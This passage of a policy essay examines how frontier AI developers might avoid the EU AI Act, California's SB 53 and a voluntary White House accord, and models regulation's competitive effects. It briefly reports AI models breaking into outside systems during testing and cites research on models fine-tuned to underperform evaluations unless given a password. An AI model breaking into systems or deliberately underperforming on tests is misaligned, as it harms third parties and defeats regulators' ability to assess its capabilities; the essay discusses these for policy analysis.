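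But a government can regulate its market as well as its territory. Yew and colleagues explain that the EU Act covers companies established elsewhere if they place their models on the EU market, and sometimes covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU. They expect companies to find ways around these provisions too. However, a foreign developer that stays out of Europe altogether gives up European customers, so those customers' money can't easily move to that developer. This weakens premise 4.

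American regulators also currently benefit from where AI companies are located. California and the federal government are the two authorities best able to bind frontier developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and many of the largest AI companies are based in California. A company could move its headquarters, but it would still want to sell to Americans.

Open-weight models are harder to control. A law can require developers to test a model before release and punish reckless releases, but nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A developer in a country that won't cooperate may also escape punishment. A national rule will therefore leave some dangerous models out of reach. The effect on voluntary safety work depends on whether those models are good enough to take customers from careful companies or make those companies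 rush. Developers outside the law's reach can also ignore any voluntary agreement they haven't signed, so they are no reason to prefer pledges to laws.

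## The view that safety should rest on voluntary agreements

Some people would rather leave frontier safety to agreements among the companies, and use existing law only against a company that lies about keeping them. Their main reason is that the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. He told members of Congress that by the time heavy-handed regulators "figure out what's going on, it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. The National Law Review adds that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack.

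Both points are stronger arguments against detailed rules than against binding ones. SB 53, for example, is binding but lets each company design its own safeguards. Supporters of voluntary agreements therefore need a reason to leave even the basic duties optional. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a voluntary approach lets companies start checking for risks before any harm occurs, without waiting for the government to license auditors. If something still goes wrong, the audits could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

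### The White House Accord

Cato was defending the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the White House's new term for AI in general.) Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The accord describes four layers of protection:

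1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

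Banks and listed companies use similar arrangements. The National Law Review says the board committee could matter because a company may have an enormous financial incentive to release a model despite unresolved risks. The committee would bring those risks to directors, whose job is to oversee the managers.

The accord's wording is weaker than its design. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the criticism comes from a former official at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security conditions with companies involved in foreign investments. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord states that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former official says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should",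 because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The former official's criticism is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's closing lines, which add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That is much closer to a promise, although it sets no deadline and doesn't define adequate controls.

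The accord also leaves out most of what would make an audit trustworthy. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define their independence, specify a testing method or require anyone to publish the results. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord doesn't set out what the board committee must do if that auditor finds a serious problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements. None of the accord's four layers lets one company inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

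AI Central, a commentary blog hostile to the accord, claims that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, signing required little new effort from the companies and may have changed little. Such arrangements also hadn't prevented the summer's break-ins.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. In January, outsiders will at least be able to ask each company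 which auditor it has hired, but they will learn less from the minimum standards if each company sets its own.

### How the FTC could act on a broken promise

Cato's case relies on the FTC to punish companies that don't do what they publicly promised. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards, but it never hired one. The FTC could respond as follows:

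1. It identifies the claim, which the company may have made openly or by implication.
2. It demands documents from the company and questions its executives.
3. It gathers evidence that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.
4. It brings a complaint before an administrative judge or asks a federal court for an injunction. Many companies settle by accepting an order.
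5. The order forbids the deception and may impose new duties, such as regular outside assessments for many years.
6. If the company breaks the order, a court can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

A first broken promise may therefore cost a company little. Large penalties usually come later, as with Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. The FTC has also lost one way of getting money for victims. Mondaq reports a case about intimate images distributed without consent, in which the agency won an injunction but couldn't obtain compensation, which one commissioner said would have been millions of dollars.

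The accord would be harder to enforce than the false claim about an auditor. A statement that companies "should" have controls is an opinion, so the FTC would probably rely on the closing commitment or on what a company later told its customers. It would also have to show that customers cared. A business buying an AI system to handle confidential records might well care about safeguards against break-ins, but someone choosing a chatbot may never have heard of the accord.

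Even a successful case would punish a company only for deception, however dangerous its conduct. A company that openly abandoned its audits and stopped advertising them would be much harder to accuse of deception. The law against deception also gives cautious lawyers the same reason to make promises vague that SB 53 does, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't require a company to have a safety framework.

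The FTC's AI cases offer few precedents for enforcing a safety pledge. Ferguson (2025), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed to actions against Workado, which misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text; Air AI, which the FTC accused of deceptive claims about earnings; and DoNotPay, which advertised an "AI lawyer". These cases concerned what a product could do for its buyers. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on the promises that AI companies make or imply, but Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* describes the policy's main target as companies that secretly steer chatbots' answers towards ideological goals. In April, Ferguson had told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an "all-purpose AI regulator", according to Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

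The FTC is nevertheless investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an unnamed person who said the agency would look for unfair and deceptive practices, and probably for harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. The same person said the first steps came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation therefore can't have started as a way to enforce the accord.

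In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked for marketing materials, privacy policies and documents about the security incidents. The marketing materials would help the FTC compare what the companies claimed with what they did. Even if a company had broken no promise, the FTC could call a practice unfair if it caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation when the investigation became public.

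The administration has since become less threatening. In the autumn, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and made Ferguson one of its leaders. In October it warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. In November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They hoped companies would report more incidents as a result. That may work, but a company that expects leniency has less reason to spend money preventing incidents.

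Cato has the opposite worry, that officials could punish a company with little justification because the accord sets no limits on the government's powers. They could, for example, use export controls to keep the company's models off the market. Companies that can't predict the penalty for breaking a promise may become more careful, or may promise less.

### Whether binding rules protect the leading companies

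Supporters of voluntary agreements can also question why large companies ask for regulation. In his 2025 remarks, Ferguson called regulation "a potent weapon wielded by incumbent firms to exclude potential rivals", citing a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler. He feared that a hasty response to AI would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents" and drive innovators abroad. He preferred to act after a company had caused concrete harm, but admitted that this approach would miss some competition problems.

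A year later Ferguson applied the argument to companies that want both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He didn't name Anthropic, but Amodei had asked the previous week for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion on both occasions.

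The argument depends on compliance costs not being lower for smaller companies. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. The larger company might welcome the law even if it didn't make anyone safer.

Legislators have addressed this worry with thresholds. The main duties in the three state laws start at $500 million in revenue, so the $100 million company in the example would avoid most of the cost. A company just over the threshold would still pay about 1% of its revenue, forty times the share that the $20 billion company pays. The thresholds therefore protect start-ups better than they protect mid-sized challengers. The EU's rules have no such threshold, so the objection is stronger there.

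A rule that helps a company by inconveniencing its rivals can also protect the public. The suspicion of self-interest applies to voluntary agreements too. AI Central points to the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did so, six companies would have drafted rules they already met, and smaller developers would have to pay to catch up. Cato, which supports the accord, also regrets that smaller companies had no part in writing it.

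Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. His objection applies at least as strongly to a private agreement among the leading companies as to a law that Congress debates in public.

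### Not signing, and not acting

The simplest way to avoid the accord is not to sign it. Microsoft, which Brookings expects SB 53 to cover, isn't among the six signatories. According to Shorouk News, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said in November that more companies might join. A new developer could still refuse. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the accord's practices as the standard for the whole industry, though it accepts that this would take time.

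A signatory could also do very little and still claim to have all four layers, for example by hiring a lenient auditor and keeping the report private. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The former investment official objects more specifically that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful systems.

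A careful signatory could therefore face the same disadvantage that critics attribute to laws that companies can avoid, because it pays for a demanding audit while its rivals buy a cheap one or none. Unlike a company bound by law, it can cut back when the cost becomes too high. This keeps it from falling far behind, but the public then loses the protection when competition is strongest.

Antitrust law makes it harder for the companies to solve this problem together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that even the signatories' meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks companies don't need a waiver to discuss safety, and several experts note that American authorities have previously let companies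 share cybersecurity information. Agreeing to delay products is legally riskier for competitors than comparing test methods, because a delay limits what customers can buy. Companies can therefore reach voluntary agreements more easily on relatively cheap safety work than on holding back a profitable model.

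## Which ways around AI law exist and which have been used

How much an avoidable rule hurts careful companies depends on how easily their rivals can avoid it. Yew and colleagues sort the ways around the EU AI Act into three tiers, by how much of the law a company escapes. A company can move outside the law's scope and have no duties under it, claim an exemption from all or some of the duties, or place its product in a category with lighter duties.

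A foreign company might avoid the EU AI Act by having a person handle its AI system's output before anything reaches the EU. The Act covers a foreign company's system if people use its output in the EU. Suppose a system outside the EU scores loan applications, and an employee there reads each score and sends a decision to a bank in Paris. The company could argue that the bank received a human decision, even if the employee followed every score without thinking.

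The Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research and development, and it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A company could label a commercial project as research, keep the findings secret and use them in its products later. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption from international whaling limits, under which it killed about 330 whales a year.

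A company could reduce its duties under the Act by selling its product in a lighter category. For example, an AI system built for schools is "high-risk" and carries heavy duties, but a company could sell much the same system as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, and its duties would be lighter. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so companies have little reason to do this yet.

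These manoeuvres are mostly hypothetical. Yew and colleagues included a manoeuvre if it counted as avoision and would save the company money. No court had interpreted the Act when they wrote in 2025, and they accept that judges may reject some of the arguments. Many of their examples concern ordinary AI products. Frontier developers have fewer options, and there is public evidence that a few of these have been used.

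### Staying under a compute threshold

A company can stay below the compute thresholds in the EU's law (10²⁵ operations) or California's SB 53 (10²⁶) by training less. A company that has never crossed California's threshold and plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can stay outside the law by cutting the run by about 17%. A frontier developer planning a run of 10²⁷ operations would have to cut it by 90%.

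Legislators use computation as a proxy for danger because a company can measure it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But the proxy is becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, when developers refine it for particular tasks or let it use more computation to answer questions. SB 53 counts the computation used to refine a model, but neither threshold counts the computation used to answer questions. A company could therefore train a model just below the threshold and make it more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. The company would have to spend more on computation for every answer, so avoiding the law this way would cost more as the model gained users. Bengio and colleagues add that more initial training still improves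 models, so a company that stays below the threshold gives up some capability.

Yew and colleagues describe two other ways to keep the count low. A developer can "distil" a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it, and the smaller model may perform nearly as well while staying under the threshold. In California this mainly helps a company that imitates somebody else's model, because training the large model already makes a company a frontier developer. A developer can also spread training across many separate devices, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing that it crossed the threshold.

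The EU has a second test for such cases. It can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, using benchmarks and other evaluations, whereas California's definition depends only on computation. A company could try to avoid the EU classification by choosing benchmarks on which its model does badly, or by training the model to do badly. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models performed on a test.

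All of this is possible, but Yew and colleagues name no developer that shrank or disguised a model to escape the Act. Officials might not notice if one did. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. A company that lied about its computation would be evading the law rather than lawfully avoiding it, but without such checks EU officials might not be able to tell the difference.

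### Keeping a model inside the company

The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model for internal work, such as writing software or designing the next model, and sell only a weaker one. It might also argue that the research exemption covers the model it keeps. The developer would lose the revenue from selling its best model, but that may matter little if the model speeds up its own research.

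California's law leaves less room for this because it also applies to models that a company trains and uses only internally. Not releasing a model mainly lets a developer avoid public disclosure, since reports on new releases are public but summaries of internal risk assessments are not.

Developers routinely use models internally before releasing them, and doing so isn't by itself an attempt to avoid the law. They need time to test a model, and a careful company may hold back a dangerous one indefinitely. An outsider who knows only that a company hasn't released a model can't tell whether the company is being careful, saving the model for its own use or avoiding the law.

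The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, which shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so the Commission can question them whatever the status of an unreleased model. A developer with no European business would be harder to reach.

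### Withholding a product from Europe

A company can also release a model in the United States and delay or withhold it in Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, studied 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, reports that, compared with the United States, companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

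GovAI found that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or withholding, and that data protection law was the biggest obstacle. Britain has a similar data protection law but fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The AI Act can explain few of these cases, since the EU adopted it only in 2024.

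Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. A month after the request, Meta said it would not release its new Llama models that handle several kinds of media in the region, and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It eventually launched the assistant in 41 European countries, at first only for text.

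Whether such a delay counts as avoiding a rule depends on the rule's purpose. Data protection law exists to protect people's personal data, and a company that stays away until it can handle Europeans' data lawfully serves that purpose. Staying away doesn't serve the purpose of a rule about catastrophic risk, because a model sold only in America can still harm Europeans. If the model can help criminals break into hospital computers, for example, withholding it from Europe would spare the company the EU's duties without making a hospital in Madrid any safer. The GovAI figures are good evidence that companies will give up European sales for a while, but because they mostly record disputes about personal data, they provide little evidence that companies do so to escape safety rules.

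### Refusing the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organisations that had signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed.

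Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). xAI's objection was narrower. It accepted that part of the Act and the Code promotes safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

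Neither company escaped a legal duty this way, because the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that refuse give up the legal certainty signatories get, and UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission has promised to check them more strictly. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expects signatories to receive smaller fines too. He also reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, a complaint that would make little sense if refusing had no drawbacks.

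A company that refuses the Code gains the freedom to choose its own methods and to argue with the Commission about what the Act requires. Refusing could become a way around the law if the Commission accepted weaker evidence from companies outside the Code, but so far the Commission plans to do the reverse. And the one chapter that xAI accepted deals with catastrophic risk.

### Releasing the weights

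The EU also places lighter duties on developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the models' design and use. These developers don't need to keep some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that this excludes exactly the frontier models. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights.

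A developer can still use the European exemption for its weaker models. It might also claim to be more open than it is, which critics call "open-washing", for example by releasing a model under a restrictive licence or without documentation. Yew and colleagues point out that the Act does not precisely define a free and open-source licence. A drawback of real openness for the developer is that rivals can use the model too.

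In October 2026 Meta released the weights of its model Muse Spark Open and kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin notes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) that the exemption rewards this kind of split. Kitson reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for it. A company also has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best model from competitors, so the split isn't good evidence that Meta was responding to the exemption. If Muse Wonder poses systemic risk under the Act, Meta would owe the full duties for it whether or not it published the weights.

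### Moving abroad

Moving its headquarters does little to help a company avoid a law that applies to everyone who sells in a market, though opponents of California's bills predicted that companies would leave. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai but keeps its European customers must still meet its duties under the EU AI Act. Europe has already used another law of this kind against a foreign company. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the American platform X over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security reports.

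Companies have argued that a law doesn't apply to them because of where their computers are. When people sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as scans of faces, Google replied that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. A developer might still reduce its obligations under the Act's copyright duty by training its models outside Europe, since lawyers disagree about whether EU copyright law covers training done there.

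### What frontier developers have escaped

| Route | Duties at stake | Cost to the company | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train below a compute threshold | EU systemic-risk duties; SB 53 | Less training, or more computation for each answer | Possible; outsiders can't easily check |
| Make a model do badly in tests | EU systemic-risk duties | Risk of exposure and punishment | Possible; researchers have shown that it works |
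| Keep the best model in-house | EU duties; public release reports in California | Lost sales | Companies use models internally; avoidance not shown |
| Call commercial work research | Potentially the whole EU Act | Limits on selling the results | Possible |
| Delay or withhold a product in the EU | Mostly data protection so far | Lost European sales | Observed |
| Refuse all or part of the EU Code | None, since the Act still applies | Stricter checks, less legal certainty | Observed at Meta and xAI |
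| Open the weights of a weaker model | Some EU documentation duties | Rivals can use the model | Release observed at Meta; avoidance not shown |
| Move abroad | Few, if the company keeps its customers | Relocation | Predicted |

On this evidence, frontier developers have avoided very few duties that concern catastrophic risk. The best-documented way around the law is delay in Europe, which mostly concerns personal data.

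The evidence is biased toward open avoidance, though, because journalists notice when Meta refuses to sign a document but have little to find when a company undercounts its computation. Enforcement is also new in Europe and has yet to begin in New York and Illinois.

Avoidance may also be rare because these laws don't yet demand much. For a careful company, SB 53 adds little beyond paperwork and the risk of a small fine. Few companies would halve a training run to avoid that. They would gain much more from doing so if the law let officials block a release for months, as Amodei and OpenAI now propose. Companies' behaviour so far is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a stricter law.

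### Changing the law instead

A company can also try to have a rule struck down, repealed or replaced. When one developer avoids a law by staying below a threshold, its rivals must still comply, but if a court strikes the law down, no company has to comply. Careful companies then lose whatever protection a common minimum standard gave them.

Three of the court cases involve xAI. On 9 April 2026 it sued to stop a Colorado law that would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to disclose how they did so. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to redesign or retrain its Grok model to express the state's opinions, violating its right to free speech. It also objected that the law covered any system affecting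 even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. That reach makes moving away pointless, so if courts accepted the objection, a developer's location would matter again.

The US Justice Department joined the case later that month. It argued that the law unconstitutionally required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. On 14 May, before any court had decided the matter, Colorado's governor signed a replacement that gave developers lighter duties, based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives this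 sequence of events, which doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

xAI has done worse in California. A district court refused to suspend a state law that makes developers disclose what their training data contains, and in July the state asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The third case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department supported xAI there too, and in August a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). None of the three laws deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models, so SB 53 would have stayed in force even if xAI had won all three cases.

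The federal government is also trying to block state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state laws, and denied those states some federal broadband money. The order can't cancel a state law. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, explains that states can keep enforcing their laws unless a court stops them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

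Congress can override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Senate once rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1. Large technology firms have nevertheless increased their lobbying for a single federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties on the main subjects covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Trahan's later revision would not override stricter state laws.

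Pre-emption wouldn't let companies escape regulation if Congress copied the duties in the state laws and enforced them well. Companies would save some duplicate paperwork, and the public would lose nothing. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, defended a national standard at a debate on 1 December, arguing that inconsistent rules weigh most on small businesses and might drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that a freeze would stop states from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

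By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 remained enforceable. The new Congress will take up the issue in January, including who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. Meanwhile, developers must prepare for New York's and Illinois's requirements without knowing how long they will last, which gives them a reason to put off expensive work that they would do only to comply.

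## How competition decides the effect of a rule: formal models

Whether careful companies fall behind rivals that avoid a rule, as critics of avoidable rules expect, depends on how much avoidance costs. A rival that spends heavily on avoiding a law may end up worse off than a company that obeys it. Researchers have built several mathematical models of safety work under competition, but most leave out avoidance. A simpler calculation, which uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of those models, shows why the cost matters.

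### When a careful company loses ground

Suppose a careful company already does all the safety work that a new law requires. The law then costs it only the paperwork, p. A careless rival can comply, which costs the same paperwork plus the safety work it has skipped so far, p + k. Or it can avoid the law at a cost of a. That cost covers whatever avoidance takes, such as lawyers, a smaller training run, lost European sales, or a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The rival picks the cheaper option, so the careful company's position relative to its rival changes by:

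min(a, p + k) − p

Let the paperwork cost 2 and the skipped safety work 6, so that complying costs the rival 8.

| Cost of avoidance | What the rival does | Rival pays | Careful company pays | Careful company's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Complies | 8 | 2 | Gains 6 |
| 5 | Avoids the law | 5 | 2 | Gains 3 |
| 1 | Avoids the law | 1 | 2 | Loses 1 |

When avoidance costs 5, the rival avoids the law and does no more safety work than before. The careful company still gains, because the rival spends more on avoidance than the careful company spends on paperwork. The careful company loses ground only if avoidance costs less than its own paperwork. Critics usually give a looser condition, that avoidance costs less than compliance. In this example, any avoidance cost between 2 and 8 meets the critics' condition but still leaves the careful company better placed than it was without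 the law.

Most of the careful company's disadvantage also existed before the law. If the same safety work would cost either company 6, the careful one started 6 behind. The gap closes if its rival fully complies. If the rival avoids the law instead, the gap narrows to 3 when avoidance costs 5 and widens to 7 when it costs 1.

Some real ways of avoiding AI law look expensive by this standard. Shrinking a training run to stay under California's threshold probably costs a developer far more than writing a framework. Hiding a breach may be much cheaper. If a company sees a one-in-ten chance of paying California's maximum penalty for one violation, its expected fine is $100,000, and a large developer could easily spend more than that on reports and legal advice. At the same odds, the expected fine under the European maximum is about $60 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Damage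 to the company's reputation would add to both figures.

This calculation counts money but not delay. It measures the careful company's competitive position, which can improve without making the public any safer, as happens when avoidance costs 5. It also assumes that the careful company always complies. If avoidance cost 1 and paperwork 2, that company could save money by avoiding the law too, so it would need some other reason to comply. Finally, the calculation treats each company's safety work as fixed, so it can't show whether a company cuts back on safety when its position worsens. A model can show this only if it lets companies choose how much to spend on safety.

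### A weak rule on the wrong company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study two companies that work on the same product one after the other. One creates a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one company or for both.
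2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The creator decides how much safety to build into the model.
4. The downstream company sees the result and decides how much to add.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can walk away instead of investing, and then both earn nothing. Neither can stay in the market and break the rule.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Call the creator's level of safety x and the final level y. If the companies split the revenue equally and all the other parameters equal 1, their profits are:

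- Creator: y/2 − x²
- Downstream company: y/2 − (y − x)²

The downstream company moves last, so we solve for its choice first. With no rule, it gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, and the cost of adding more rises to match that gain at 0.25 units. It stops there whatever the creator did. The creator knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it also stops at 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

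Suppose the regulator tries to raise safety by setting a minimum of 0.40 for the downstream company alone. The product's safety then falls by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40. The creator can stop investing, because the law makes its partner bring the product up to 0.40. Its half of the revenue falls to 0.20, but the creator has no costs, so it keeps more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The downstream company makes the whole investment and earns 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than walking away.

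The table gives the results of this rule and some others, calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas with the same equal split.

| Legal minimum | Creator's level | Final safety | Creator's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the downstream company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 for the downstream company | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
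| 0.50 for the creator | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 for the creator and 1.00 for the downstream company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split of revenue, the minimum backfires only between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the creator earns more by investing than it would from half of such a small revenue. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, but it can leave the downstream company with no profit. At 0.80, for example, the creator invests just enough to keep the downstream company from walking away and takes all the profit itself. If the creator receives only 20% of the revenue, safety falls only for minimums between 0.45 and 0.50.

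Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for any split that gives both companies a share. In their proof, they set the minimum just below the level the product would have reached without it. Letting safety fall to that minimum costs the creator almost no revenue, and it saves a good part of its investment because the law obliges its partner to make up the difference. The theorem does not establish how large the harm is. In their worked example, the minimum is 0.49 and the companies renegotiate the split, so the creator ends up with almost 88% of the revenue, but safety falls by only 0.01.

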